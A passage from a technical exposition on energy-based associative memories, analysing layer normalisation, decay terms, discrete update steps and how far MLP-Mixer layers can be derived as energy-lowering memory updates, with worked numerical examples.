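H_v removes the mean of x and the part of x that points along g, then divides what is left by ‖c‖. The product x·H_v x is the squared length of the remainder, divided by ‖c‖, so it is never negative and L_v is convex. H_v x is zero exactly when x is a linear combination of **1** and v, which are the two null directions. Model C has only v as a null direction.

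Karakida and colleagues plotted the energy of a network with two visible neurons and found minima along lines parallel to v₁ = v₂ instead of at isolated points. These lines come from the null direction **1** and would appear with any weights. Two neurons are a special case because the centred state is always a multiple of (1, −1), so the exact formula has only two possible outputs and the energy is constant on each side of the line v₁ = v₂. g can vary continuously only when there are at least three neurons.

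The null direction along v allows a change to the equation of motion. Replace the decay term −v by −αv, where α is any number:

τ_v dv/dt = ξᵀf − αv

In the original proof, the visible neurons contribute −(ξᵀf − v)·dg/dt to the rate of change of the energy. But dg/dt = H_v dv/dt, and H_v is symmetric, so

v·dg/dt = (H_v v)·dv/dt = 0

Geometrically, g moves on a sphere inside the plane of mean-zero vectors, so its velocity is perpendicular both to g and to **1**, and hence to v. Any multiple of v can therefore be added to the bracket without changing the result. Choosing the multiple that turns the bracket into ξᵀf − αv gives

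−(ξᵀf − αv)·dg/dt = −τ_v (dv/dt)ᵀ H_v (dv/dt) ≤ 0

The energy still never rises, whatever α is. Krotov and Hopfield made this point for model C, and Tang and Kopp used it with α = 0 for the MLP-Mixer layer. Setting α = 0 matters because a layer with a skip connection adds to its whole input, and decay would remove part of that input.

If the hidden neurons settle instantly, one can say more about what α does. Since H_v v = 0, the activations obey

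τ_v dg/dt = H_v ξᵀf(ξg)

and α has dropped out. It still influences ‖c‖, by which H_v divides, but this only changes the speed. Starting from the same v, networks with different values of α move g along the same path on the sphere and differ only in how fast they follow it. Dropping the decay term thus cannot change which memory such a network approaches.

### A state that grows without limit

The price of dropping the decay term is that v may never come to rest. With α = 0 and hidden neurons that settle instantly, the length of the centred state changes at the rate

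d‖c‖/dt = (1/τ_v) Σ_μ h_μ f(h_μ)

For ReLU, GELU and tanh, h and f(h) never have opposite signs, so no term in the sum is negative and the length never shrinks. Once g has settled, the rate is constant, and unless it is zero, v grows in proportion to time while the energy stays the same. The mean v̄ can also drift without affecting the energy.

A network with one ReLU hidden neuron and one stored pattern ξ, a mean-zero vector of length 1, shows how this affects recall. Suppose the centred state starts with a component of 1 along ξ and a component of 1 perpendicular to it. Every update adds a multiple of ξ, so without decay the perpendicular component stays at 1 while the component along ξ outgrows it. With decay, the perpendicular component shrinks exponentially and v settles at ξ.

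| | With decay (α = 1) | Without decay (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the angle to fall from 45° to about 6° | 2.3 τ_v | 9.4 τ_v |
| Further time to reach about 0.6° | 2.3 τ_v | 90 τ_v |
| Final length of the centred state | 1 | No limit |

Both versions recall the same pattern, but without decay each further improvement takes much longer, because an update of fixed size rotates a long vector less than a short one. The version without decay also keeps the original cue in v permanently, as a shrinking share of the total.

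Krotov and colleagues stress that one can normally read out a settled memory at any later time. Without decay, this is true of the normalised vector g but not of v, whose length depends on the readout time.

### The small constant in real implementations

Real layer normalisation adds a small constant ε inside the square root, so that it never divides by zero. In the unit-length version,

L_v = √(‖c‖² + ε) and g = c/√(‖c‖² + ε)

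(Implementations add ε to the mean of the squares, which corresponds to Nε here.) The length of g is now always below 1. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) accordingly describes the outputs, before gain and shift, as lying within a ball. The visible group's energy is no longer zero:

v·g − L_v = −ε/√(‖c‖² + ε) = −√ε·√(1 − ‖g‖²)

This function is a shallow bowl inside the ball. Its value rises from −√ε at the centre to zero at the surface, where its slope becomes infinite. The constraint still confines g to the ball, but g approaches the surface only as the length of v tends to infinity.

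The bowl is usually negligible. With ε = 10⁻⁵ in the implementation's convention, a vector whose spread is 1 gives an output with 99.9995% of its full length, while a spread of only 0.001 gives about 30%. In their tutorial, Krotov and colleagues drop this energy because it is of order ε. That holds for a vector with an ordinary spread, but for a nearly constant vector the energy is of order √ε, over 300 times larger for this value of ε.

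The constant ε also removes one of the null directions. Adding the same number to every entry of v still changes nothing, but stretching v now lengthens g slightly, and H_v v = εc/(‖c‖² + ε)^(3/2) instead of zero. Dropping the decay term can therefore make the energy increase. In the one-pattern network, if the centred state points exactly along the pattern and is longer than 1, the energy rises slowly, by at most ε/2 in total.

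There is an exact repair, which is to multiply the visible group's energy by the same α as the decay term:

E_α = α[v·g − L_v] + [h·f − L_h] − f·ξg

The derivative of the first bracket with respect to g is v, so −∂E_α/∂g = ξᵀf − αv, and the original proof applies without any null direction. For α = 0, the visible group's energy disappears. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses this combination in a transformer variant designed around an energy. Its equation for the tokens has no decay term, and its energy has no term for the token layer itself, so its proof of descent holds for any ε. Hoover, Liang and colleagues also state that the network is guaranteed to reach a fixed point, but their proof does not establish this for the token vectors, which could keep growing for the reason given above.

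The repair works for every convex Lagrangian. With the identity as g, for example, one could drop the decay term and the energy, −Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·v), would still fall. But for ReLU or GELU hidden neurons that energy has no lower bound, and the activations would grow without limit along with the state. Layer normalisation confines the growth to the length and mean of v, which the hidden neurons do not receive.

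### Gain and shift

The Energy Transformer's layer normalisation has one learned gain γ for all features and a separate learned shift δᵢ for each. Without ε, its Lagrangian is

L_v = γ√N ‖c‖ + δ·v, which gives g = γ√N c/‖c‖ + δ

The extra term δ·v appears in both v·g and L_v, so the visible group's energy is still zero. According to Santos and colleagues, the constraint is now a ball of radius γ√N centred on δ. The null directions don't change. Santos and colleagues explicitly assume that the gain is positive. This is necessary because a negative gain would make L_v concave, and the update would then raise the energy instead of lowering it.

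Standard layer normalisation has a separate gain γᵢ for each feature. When the gains differ, the Jacobian is not symmetric, so no Lagrangian exists. The derivative of output i with respect to input j is γᵢ times entry ij of a symmetric matrix, while the derivative of output j with respect to input i is γⱼ times the same entry. For v = (1, 2, 6) and gains (1, 2, 1), these derivatives are −0.13 and −0.25 for the first two features.

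*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* shows that a separate gain for each component turns the sphere of outputs into an ellipsoid, unless all gains have the same absolute value. Even then a Lagrangian may not exist, because mixing gains of 1 and −1 preserves the sphere but makes the Jacobian asymmetric.

One can save the energy by moving the gains into the weights. If W is the matrix that follows the normalisation and n is the normalised vector before gain and shift, then

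W(γ ⊙ n + δ) = (W diag(γ)) n + Wδ

where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of the gains. The normalisation is now the plain one, W diag(γ) takes the role of ξ, and Wδ becomes a constant input to the hidden neurons, which the hidden Lagrangian can absorb. But symmetric weights now require the matrix leading out of the hidden neurons to be the transpose of W diag(γ). A layer that uses W on the way in and Wᵀ on the way out does not satisfy this unless all gains are equal.

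The difference can determine whether the energy rises or falls. With v and the gains from the example, no shift, unit-length normalisation, and a single ReLU hidden neuron with W = (−2, −1, 1), the match between W and the output of the normalisation starts at 2.405. The energy is minus half the square of this match. Adding 0.1 times Wᵀ to v lowers the match to 2.402, so the energy rises. Adding 0.1 times (−2, −2, 1), which includes the gains, raises the match to 2.411, so the energy falls.

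## From continuous time to one layer update

Krotov and Hopfield's two-group network runs in continuous time, and its hidden neurons have their own states. A layer instead computes its hidden values once, directly from the input, and then updates the input once. Two changes turn the network into a layer. The first makes the hidden neurons infinitely fast, which removes them from the equations. The second replaces the remaining differential equation with a single discrete update.

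### Eliminating the hidden neurons

The hidden states obey τ_h dh/dt = ξg(v) − h. For a fixed v, they approach ξg exponentially, and the gap shrinks by a factor of e in each interval τ_h. In the adiabatic limit, τ_h goes to zero and the gap closes instantly, so that at every moment

h = ξg(v)

The term comes from physics. As Krotov explains, the visible neurons move "adiabatically", meaning so slowly that the hidden neurons have time to settle at each stage. Substituting h into the visible equation gives

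τ_v dv/dt = ξᵀf(ξg(v)) − v

The energy also becomes simpler. Its hidden part is h·f − L_h and its interaction part is −f·ξg. With h = ξg, the products h·f and f·ξg cancel, which leaves the effective energy

E = [v·g − L_v] − L_h(ξg)

If each hidden neuron responds only to its own state, the last term is −Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·g). The formula can also include the bias vectors that most MLPs add after each matrix multiplication. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (Holtzman, Krotov and Hanin, 2026) includes a hidden bias b, which changes L_h(ξg) to L_h(ξg + b), and a visible bias c, which adds the term −c·g.

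If L_h is convex, h = ξg is also the hidden state with the lowest energy for the given g. Convexity means that L_h lies above each of its tangents, so L_h(ξg) ≥ L_h(h) + f·(ξg − h), and rearranging this gives

h·f − L_h(h) − f·ξg ≥ −L_h(ξg)

In the one-bit memory with ξ = 2 and a tanh hidden neuron, the effective energy is ½v² − ln cosh 2v. If the memory starts at v = 1, h = −1, the hidden neuron jumps to h = 2 and the energy drops from 2.35 to −0.83 before v moves.

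Ota and Taki also eliminate the hidden neurons, but in a noisy network, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. As the noise in the hidden neurons goes to zero, the probability concentrates on h = ξg.

We can eliminate the hidden neurons this simply only because they receive input only from the visible group. In Krotov's network with two stacked hidden layers, we can eliminate the top layer in the same way. But the middle layer also receives feedback from the top one, so its settled state appears on both sides of the equation that determines it. A single forward pass does not generally solve such an equation. A layer that computes its hidden values once therefore corresponds to a memory with one hidden group, or with several that each connect only to the visible neurons.

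### Model A: recovering the dense associative memory

Krotov and Hopfield use the limit to recover their 2016 memory, in a special case that they call model A. Its visible Lagrangian is L_v = Σᵢ |vᵢ|, whose gradient is the sign function, so gᵢ = σᵢ = ±1. Since vᵢσᵢ = |vᵢ|, the visible group's own energy is zero, and

E = −Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·σ)

This is exactly the energy of the dense associative memory.

The states v still change continuously, but the energy depends only on their signs. Between sign changes, each vᵢ drifts towards its current input

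Δᵢ = Σ_μ ξ_μi f(ξ_μ·σ)

while the energy stays constant. Neuron i flips when vᵢ crosses zero, which happens only if Δᵢ has the opposite sign to σᵢ. For convex F, such a flip lowers the energy by at least 2|Δᵢ|. Neurons usually cross zero at different times, so one-at-a-time updating arises without a rule that imposes it.

However, the dynamics do not exactly follow the 2016 rule, which gives each neuron the value with the lower energy. In model A, the input Δᵢ includes the neuron's own contribution to each match, and for convex F this contribution favours the value the neuron already has. For example, with two visible neurons, the single pattern (1, −1) and F(x) = ½x², the match at σ = (1, 1) is zero, so both inputs are zero and both states decay towards zero without ever crossing it. The 2016 rule would flip either neuron, because doing so lowers the energy from 0 to −2. Model A has the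 same energy as the dense memory but can come to rest in additional states.

### The limit in a layer and in a circuit

An ordinary feed-forward network computes W₁x exactly and keeps no hidden state from one layer to the next. It therefore has no τ_h, and no ratio τ_h/τ_v that must be small for the approximation to hold. Taking the adiabatic limit here means choosing, from the networks that the two equations describe, the one whose formula matches the layer, rather than approximating a physical process.

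The same formula follows without any limit if the two groups take turns. A step of length τ_h in the hidden equation gives

h′ = h + (ξg − h) = ξg

whatever h was before. If the visible neurons then take their step using h′, the result is the same as in the adiabatic limit. A layer can thus be read as one hidden update followed by one visible update. Updating both groups simultaneously would give a different formula, because the visible neurons would receive f(h) from the old hidden state.

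*Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (Bacvanski, You and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits in which each neuron's state is the voltage on a capacitor, and its time constant is the capacitance times a resistance. The connections are resistors that carry signals in both directions, so the weights are symmetric. Since no circuit has zero capacitance, τ_h cannot be zero, and the design instead requires τ_h to be much smaller than τ_v.

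Bacvanski and colleagues' simplest network computes the exclusive-or of two bits. It has three visible neurons, two of which stay fixed at the inputs, and four hidden neurons, one for each row of the truth table. They report that τ_h = τ_v/10 is enough for perfect performance. This is a mild test of the limit, because for each pair of inputs the energy has only one minimum, at the correct answer. The resting states don't depend on the time constants, so any ratio would eventually give the right output. The ratio can matter when the network could settle into any of several memories, as in their second network, which corrects single-bit errors using 16 stored codewords.

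Such circuits are built for speed. Bacvanski and colleagues estimate convergence times between 6 and 149 nanoseconds from the published specifications of five amplifiers. They calculate the smallest time constant each amplifier can support and multiply it by ten. But if the hidden neurons have this time constant and the visible ones are ten times slower, the estimate covers only one visible time constant, and settling would take several times longer. They also warn that the capacitance of the wires in a large array eventually slows the neurons and invalidates the analysis.

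### Replacing the differential equation with one step

To run the remaining equation on a digital computer, one advances it in steps of some length Δt. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, treats the rate of change as constant during each step. With the adjustable decay coefficient α that layer normalisation permits, it gives

v′ = v + (Δt/τ_v) [ξᵀf(ξg) − αv]

For Δt = τ_v, this becomes

v′ = (1 − α)v + ξᵀf(ξg)

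With full decay (α = 1), the update replaces the old state, while with α = 0 it is added to the old state, as in a skip connection. Krotov and Hopfield choose Δt = τ_v with α = 1 to obtain attention, and Karakida and colleagues choose it with α = 0 to obtain an MLP-Mixer layer. Holtzman and colleagues make the same choice "for simplicity". All three groups choose this step length because it gives the desired formula, not because it follows the continuous path accurately.

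Simulations meant to follow the path use much shorter steps. Bacvanski and colleagues simulate a small transformer-like circuit for a total time of 10τ_v, using steps of τ_v/100 in training and τ_v/1,000 in testing.

Without decay, the size of the update relative to v is a better measure of how far the state moves than the ratio Δt/τ_v. For ReLU hidden neurons, multiplying ξ by √s multiplies the update by s. A step of length sτ_v with weights ξ is therefore identical to a step of length τ_v with weights √s ξ, so training can make the update any size by rescaling the weights.

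The proof that the energy falls covers only infinitesimal changes, so a long step can raise the energy. For example, in model A with one visible neuron, one ReLU hidden neuron and ξ = 1, v starts at 10 and decays to 1 in continuous time, while σ stays at +1 and the energy stays at −½. A single step of length 1.2τ_v instead gives v′ = 10 + 1.2 × (1 − 10) = −0.8. σ flips to −1, the hidden neuron switches off, and the energy rises to 0.

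### Why a full step can still lower the energy

For a normalised layer with a skip connection and convex F, a short argument shows that no step can raise the energy, however long it is. It needs no calculus of small changes. Write the effective energy as E = −Φ(g), where Φ(g) = Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·g). The visible group adds nothing, because layer normalisation contributes only a constraint. The update is

v′ = v + sΔ, with Δ = ξᵀf(ξg) and s = Δt/τ_v > 0

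and g′ is the normalised version of v′.

1. Normalising v selects the point x of the allowed ball with the largest v·x. Therefore v·g ≥ v·g′.
2. For the same reason, v′·g′ ≥ v′·g.
3. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives (v′ − v)·(g′ − g) ≥ 0. Since v′ − v = sΔ, it follows that Δ·(g′ − g) ≥ 0.
4. Φ is convex because F is, and its gradient at g is Δ. A convex function lies above its tangents, so Φ(g′) ≥ Φ(g) + Δ·(g′ − g) ≥ Φ(g).

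The energy −Φ therefore cannot rise. Step 4 relies on symmetric weights, because Δ would generally not be the gradient of Φ if the matrix leading out of the hidden neurons were not ξᵀ. The argument also needs F to be convex, which is optional in continuous time when the hidden neurons settle instantly. ReLU satisfies this condition, but GELU does not.

As a numerical check, take v = (1, 2, 6) and a single ReLU hidden neuron with ξ = (−2, −2, 1). The largest possible match between ξ and a normalised vector is √6 ≈ 2.4495, so the lowest possible energy is −3.

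| Step length | Match ξ·g′ | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| No step | 2.4054 | −2.8929 |
| 0.1τ_v | 2.4165 | −2.9197 |
| τ_v | 2.4428 | −2.9837 |
| 10τ_v | 2.4493 | −2.9996 |

Long steps are safe here because the energy is minus a convex function, so it curves downwards or is linear along every straight line. If it starts to fall along a line, it keeps falling until the constraint stops the movement. When a method minimises a convex function, by contrast, a long step can overshoot the minimum and make the function rise again.

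The argument also gives a minimum size for the drop. If c and c′ are the centred states before and after the step, and θ is the angle between them, the energy falls by at least

(‖c‖ + ‖c′‖)(1 − cos θ)/s

For the full step in the table, this bound is 0.0901 and the actual drop is 0.0908. If one applies the same layer repeatedly, with ReLU hidden neurons, the centred state never gets shorter and the energy has a lower limit, so the drops must add up to a finite total and the angles must shrink towards zero. This does not quite prove that g settles at one point, since infinitely many shrinking turns can still add up to an endless drift.

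With −Φ as the energy, the small constant ε that real implementations add to the normalisation does not affect the result. Step 3 holds whenever g is the gradient of a convex function, and normalisation with ε still is. The hidden and visible biases do not affect the result either, because Φ remains convex with them.

The closest published result comes from optimisation. In *Projected Subgradient Ascent for Convex Maximization*, Felzenszwalb and Lee (2025) study a method that adds a multiple of the gradient to the current point and then moves to the nearest point of a convex set. They prove that this never lowers a convex function, whatever the multiple. Their proof combines two optimality inequalities in the same way. For hidden activations that never have the opposite sign to their input, such as ReLU, the normalised layer is exactly one step of this method. Normalisation removes length,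 so c + sΔ and g + (s/‖c‖)Δ give the same g′, and the multiple is s/‖c‖.

Felzenszwalb and Lee also prove that, on a bounded set in finite dimensions, the method's accumulation points are stationary, meaning that no move within the set gives a first-order improvement. That theorem requires the multiples to stay above some positive number. In a layer without decay, ‖c‖ can grow without limit, which shrinks the multiple to zero, so the descent result still holds but the convergence theorem does not directly apply.

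If the step becomes infinitely long, the old state no longer matters and g′ is the normalised gradient. *A Generalization of Principal Component Analysis* (2019) uses this update to find important directions in data, and *Regularized Consensus PCA* (2015) credits the algorithm to Journée, Nesterov, Richtárik and Sepulchre (2010).

### Full steps with decay

With α = 1, the visible group's own energy counts again, and the safe step length is limited. The update is v′ = v + s(Δ − v). Assume that both Lagrangians are convex and now let Φ(g) stand for L_h(ξg), which also covers softmax. Two tangent inequalities bound the change in energy. The visible group's energy is a convex function of g whose slope at g′ is v′, so it increases by at most v′·(g′ − g). The term −Φ increases by at most −Δ·(g′ − g). Adding these and using the formula for v′ gives

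E′ − E ≤ (v′ − Δ)·(g′ − g) = −((1 − s)/s)(v′ − v)·(g′ − g)

The product (v′ − v)·(g′ − g) is never negative, by step 3 above, so the energy cannot rise for any s between 0 and 1, including the full step s = 1. Beyond s = 1 the energy can rise, as the example with 1.2τ_v showed. If that example starts further from zero, the energy rises even when the step is only slightly longer than τ_v. For a memory with decay, Δt = τ_v is thus the longest step that cannot raise the energy for any choice of convex Lagrangians.

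This result also covers model A, where a full step updates all the signs at once:

σ′ = sign(ξᵀf(ξσ))

Simultaneous updates can make a classical Hopfield network oscillate, as in the example of two neurons joined by a connection of −1. That network sets Tᵢᵢ = 0, so its energy is not concave. With the pattern (1, −1) and a hidden neuron, the same two visible neurons receive zero input at (1, 1) instead of −1, so they are not driven to flip back and forth. Self-support prevents this oscillation and also gives model A its additional resting states.

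Some recent work still uses the small-step proof for whole layers. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) build a language model that applies one energy-based block repeatedly. To show that its energy eventually falls, they write the difference in energy between successive applications as a time derivative and expand it using the Jacobian of the normalisation. This calculation is valid for small steps, but a block takes a finite one. If the energy is minus a convex function of the normalised state, the tangent argument proves descent over the whole step. Other energies need a separate proof or a direct measurement.

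## Deriving an MLP-Mixer layer, premise by premise

Tang and Kopp derive a Mixer layer from Krotov and Hopfield's two-group network. They choose two Lagrangians, assume the hidden neurons settle instantly, drop the decay term and take one full time step.

### The derivation

The visible neurons get the layer-normalisation Lagrangian. The hidden neurons get a sum over separate neurons, with a function F that stays open for now:

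L_v = √(Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²) and L_h = Σ_μ F(h_μ)

The gradients of these functions are the activations, LayerNorm(v) for the visible group and σ = F′ for the hidden group. With an adjustable decay coefficient α, the two equations of motion become

τ_v dv/dt = ξᵀσ(h) − αv

τ_h dh/dt = ξ·LayerNorm(v) − h

Letting τ_h go to zero gives h = ξ·LayerNorm(v). Setting α = 0 removes the decay, which the null direction of L_v permits. A single Euler step of length Δt = τ_v then gives

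v(t+1) = v(t) + ξᵀσ(ξ·LayerNorm(v(t)))

Each part of this formula has a counterpart in the layer. For channel mixing, v is one row of the patch table.

| Memory update | Mixer's channel-mixing step |
|---|---|
| v(t), added unchanged | Skip connection |
| LayerNorm(v(t)) | Layer normalisation |
| ξ | First weight matrix, W₃ |
| σ = F′ | GELU |
| ξᵀ | Second weight matrix, W₄ |

The skip connection, the position of the normalisation and the two matrices around a nonlinearity all follow from the structure of the network, but the activation function does not. Ota and Taki (2023) restate the derivation in *iMixer* and choose GELU at the end. Any other function of a single hidden neuron would fit equally well, so the derivation cannot explain why Mixer uses GELU.

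The same formula covers a second model that appeared within days of Mixer. *Do You Even Need Attention?* (Melas-Kyriazi, 2021) replaces the attention layers of a vision transformer with MLPs that act across patches. The resulting model reached 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.9% for the original transformer. Tang and Kopp call the two architectures essentially equivalent.

Their abstract lists Mixer layers among the models that Krotov and Hopfield's theory recovers, and Ota and Taki likewise write that the network "essentially reproduces" the mixing layers. The match holds only if the second weight matrix is the transpose of the first, a constraint that Mixer does not impose.

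### Seven premises

Some of the premises are necessary for the formulas to match, and others only for the energy to fall.

| Premise | What it is for | Does a Mixer layer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons settle instantly | Formula | Yes, a layer computes its hidden values directly |
| No decay | Formula | Yes, the skip connection keeps the whole input |
| Step length of exactly τ_v | Formula | Yes, by choice of units |
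| Tied weights | Formula and energy | No, training leaves the two matrices independent |
| Normalisation over the axis being mixed | Formula and energy | In channel mixing only |
| Activation function that never decreases | Energy over a full step | No, GELU decreases below about −0.75 |
| No biases | Formula | No, but the energy can include them |

The last three premises differ greatly in how much their failure matters. An example in which every premise holds gives a baseline for comparison.

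### A layer that recalls one of two patterns

Consider a network with three visible neurons, ReLU as the activation function, and two stored patterns, (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). States are normalised to length 1. Both patterns have mean zero and length √2, so a state that points along one of them has a match of √2 with it. Its match with the other pattern is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. The energy is minus half the sum of the squared positive matches, so it equals −1 at either pattern and is higher at every other state.

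The starting vector v = (1, 1, −2) has mean zero and length √6 ≈ 2.45, so its normalised version is (0.41, 0.41, −0.82). Its match with the first pattern is 0 and with the second is 1.22, which gives an energy of −0.75. The update adds 1.22 times the second pattern. Applying the same layer repeatedly gives the following.

| Updates | State v | Length of v | Angle to second pattern | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
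| 0 | (1, 1, −2) | 2.45 | 30.0° | −0.750 |
| 1 | (1, 2.22, −3.22) | 4.04 | 17.6° | −0.908 |
| 2 | (1, 3.57, −4.57) | 5.89 | 12.0° | −0.957 |
| 3 | (1, 4.96, −5.96) | 7.81 | 9.0° | −0.975 |
| 4 | (1, 6.35, −7.35) | 9.77 | 7.2° | −0.984 |

The first update closes 63% of the gap between the starting energy and −1. Progress then slows, as expected without decay, and the angle takes 35 updates to fall below 1°. The first entry of v never changes, because the second pattern is zero there.

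Starting from v = (3, −1, −2) leads to the other pattern. Both patterns match initially, the first with 1.07 and the second with 0.27. The update adds them in these proportions, so the state moves more towards the first pattern. After two updates the match with the second pattern is negative and its hidden neuron switches off. The energy falls from −0.607 to −0.695, −0.798 and −0.872 over three updates, and the state keeps turning towards (1, −1, 0).

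The outcome depends only on the direction of the centred state. Each pattern attracts states from 150° of the circle of directions, and in the remaining 60° the state does not move. At (−1, 0, 1), for instance, both matches are negative, so ReLU outputs zero for both hidden neurons and the layer returns its input unchanged. The energy there is 0, the highest possible value. A state on the boundary between the two 150° regions, in the direction of (1, 0, −1), also stays there, with an energy of −0.5, but any small deviation from that direction sends it to one of the patterns. The network therefore satisfies the descent guarantee everywhere but recalls neither pattern from a sixth of its starting directions.

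### Normalising the wrong axis

The code published by Tolstikhin and colleagues confirms that Mixer normalises the rows of the table even in token mixing, where the MLP then acts on the columns. The derivation, applied to a column, instead requires normalising that column over the patches.

A table with three patches and three channels shows that the difference matters.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
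|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Patch 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The first column is the vector (1, 1, −2) from before. Normalised on its own, it matches only the second pattern. Mixer instead normalises each row, so the values in the other two channels also affect the result. The first column becomes (0.71, −0.71, −0.82), which has a match of 1.41 with the first pattern and only 0.11 with the second. With the same two patterns and ReLU, token mixing then changes the column to (2.41, −0.30, −2.11). This moves it mainly towards the first pattern instead of the second, and raises the column's own energy from −0.75 to −0.51.

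A column therefore does not behave as a separate memory, but the table as a whole can. The construction comes from the Energy Transformer. There, as Krotov and colleagues set out, every token has its own layer-normalisation Lagrangian, the visible Lagrangian is the sum of these, and the energy may be any function of the whole normalised table. Let G be the table after row-wise normalisation and Gᵢ its column i. Then choose

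E = −Σᵢ Σ_μ F(ξ_μ·Gᵢ)

The gradient of this energy with respect to column i is −ξᵀσ(ξGᵢ), so a step against it gives the token-mixing update, with the normalisation along the same axis as in Mixer. The proof for a full step also carries over, because its inequalities hold for each row and can be summed. In the example, the same step that raises the energy of the first column lowers the energy of the table from −1.05 to −1.24.

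This version also works with unequal learned gains, which break the symmetry between the two matrices in channel mixing. In token mixing, each column holds one channel, so all its entries share one gain γᵢ. Dividing that column's share of the energy by γᵢ cancels the extra factor that differentiation produces. The full-step proof still holds for positive gains. The learned shift adds the same number to every entry of a column and acts as a constant input to that column's hidden neurons.

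However, the repair makes the memory much larger. For Mixer-B/16, the state grows from a column of 196 numbers to a table of 150,528, and each of the 384 stored patterns occurs 768 times, once per channel. *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP* similarly describes the layers as one much wider MLP whose weight matrix is a Kronecker product (here, copies of one small matrix along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Only one entry in 768 of the wider token-mixing matrix can be nonzero. The copies affect one another because normalisation fixes the length of each row. If one channel's value grows at a patch, the normalised values of the other channels at that patch change too.

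One could also change the network instead of the interpretation. Karakida and colleagues normalised over both axes at once, treating the table as one long vector, because this fits their version of the theory more naturally. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, an otherwise ordinary Mixer reached 89.6% accuracy with this normalisation and 91.0% with the usual one over channels. They suggest that accuracy falls because normalising over both axes makes the patches too similar. The table-wide energy shows that the theory does not require this change.

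### GELU and the missing convexity

GELU multiplies its input x by P(x), the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. For large positive x this probability is close to 1, so GELU behaves like ReLU. For negative x the output is negative but small, and it returns to zero as x goes to minus infinity. GELU must therefore decrease over part of its range. Its slope, as *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives it, is

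P(x) + x·p(x)

where p is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution. The slope is zero at x ≈ −0.75, where GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17. Below that point the slope is negative, with a lowest value of about −0.13 at x = −√2. The designers of the function considered this an advantage. According to *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), curvature and non-monotonicity may make complicated functions easier to approximate.

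Using GELU has two consequences for the memory. The milder one is a change in what the layer recalls. F, the integral of GELU, has its minimum at 0 and rises on both sides, without limit for positive inputs and towards ¼ for negative ones. Each hidden neuron contributes −F to the energy, so a negative match now lowers the energy too. In the two-pattern example, the flat region around (−1, 0, 1) becomes a shallow well with an energy of about −0.16. A state that starts nearby turns towards that point, even though it is not a stored pattern. The wells of the stored patterns also shift slightly. Near the second pattern, the first has a negative match and pushes the state away from itself, so the layer settles about 6° from the second pattern.

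More seriously, F is no longer convex, so the proof that a full step cannot raise the energy fails. The energy does rise, for example, when both patterns are three times as long, (3, −3, 0) and (0, 3, −3), and the step starts from the short vector v = (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). Both matches are negative, at −3.21 and −0.80.

| Step | Energy with GELU |
|---|---|
| No step | −0.346 |
| One tenth of a full step | −0.444 |
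| Full step | −0.282 |

The update points downhill, but the full step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side of the well. With ReLU, this state would not move.

The failure has a limit, because GELU's slope is never far below zero. Let ‖c‖ and ‖c′‖ be the lengths of the centred state before and after the step, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of ξᵀξ, which measures how strongly the weights can amplify a vector. Repeating the full-step argument with a correction for the negative slope shows that the energy cannot rise if

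‖c‖ + ‖c′‖ ≥ 0.129 λ

In the example with the longer patterns, λ is 27, so the right-hand side is 3.48, while the two lengths add up to 1.24. With the original patterns, λ is 3 and the right-hand side is 0.39, so every start in the first example is safe. Repeated updates never shorten the centred state, so the condition becomes easier to satisfy. A real layer normalises to length √N instead of 1, and the condition then has the same form, with the spread of v in place of its length. For a trained Mixer, whether the condition holds depends on the size of the weights relative to the spread of the internal states, which one can measure.

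Karakida and colleagues saw the energy rise slightly in a simulation with symmetric weights and GELU, and they attribute the rise to GELU's F. That explanation is incomplete, because they solved the equations in continuous time with hidden neurons that settle instantly, and under those conditions the energy falls for any F, convex or not. The numerical solver's finite steps are one possible cause, since a convex F would protect against such a rise and GELU's F is not convex.

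### Biases

Mixer's MLPs have bias vectors, although its published equations omit them. The derivation also has no biases, so strictly speaking its formulas differ from those of the actual MLPs. Of the seven premises, the absence of biases is the easiest to give up.

The energy can include biases on both the output and the hidden layer, and the full-step proof still holds. The output bias acts as the constant input current that Krotov and Hopfield allow for the visible neurons. In the hidden layer, a negative bias with ReLU sets a threshold, so a neuron with a bias of −0.5 outputs zero for any match below 0.5.

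An output bias does change what the memory recalls, because it pulls every state in the same direction. In the ReLU example, the layer leaves (−1, 0, 1) unchanged. With a bias of (0, 0.1, −0.1), a tenth of the second pattern, each update moves the state slightly toward that pattern. After six updates, the state's match with the second pattern is positive, and the layer begins to recall that pattern by default.

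In practice, biases seem to matter little for accuracy. Karakida and colleagues tested them in a Mixer variant that runs its two mixing steps in parallel. On CIFAR-10 it reached 89.77% with biases and 89.80% without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### How much of the layer the derivation covers

With tied weights and equal positive gains, the formula for channel mixing is exactly one update of an associative memory. In each block of Mixer-B/16, the two channel-mixing matrices hold about 4.7 million weights, or 97% of the mixing weights, while the two token-mixing matrices hold about 0.15 million. Token mixing also matches exactly if its weights are tied, but only as an update of the whole table. Tang and Kopp's derivation is for a single vector, so it does not give the token-mixing result.

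Choosing a different energy fixes the failed premises about the axis and the biases. GELU weakens the guarantee for short states and large weights. Tied weights are the only failed premise that restricts the layer itself, because a Mixer trains two separate matrices and the memory has only one.

The derivation treats each mixing step as a separate memory with its own energy. It does not cover the projection that turns patches into vectors, or the averaging and linear classifier at the end of the network. It also places no condition on the contents of ξ, so it holds for random weights before training as well as for trained ones, and does not show that the rows of ξ are memories in any useful sense. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026), which treats the attention and MLP parts of a transformer as energy-lowering updates, also leaves this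 question open. For one of its energies, it calls the link to memory "unclear", along with the convergence guarantees and capacity limits that would normally come with it.

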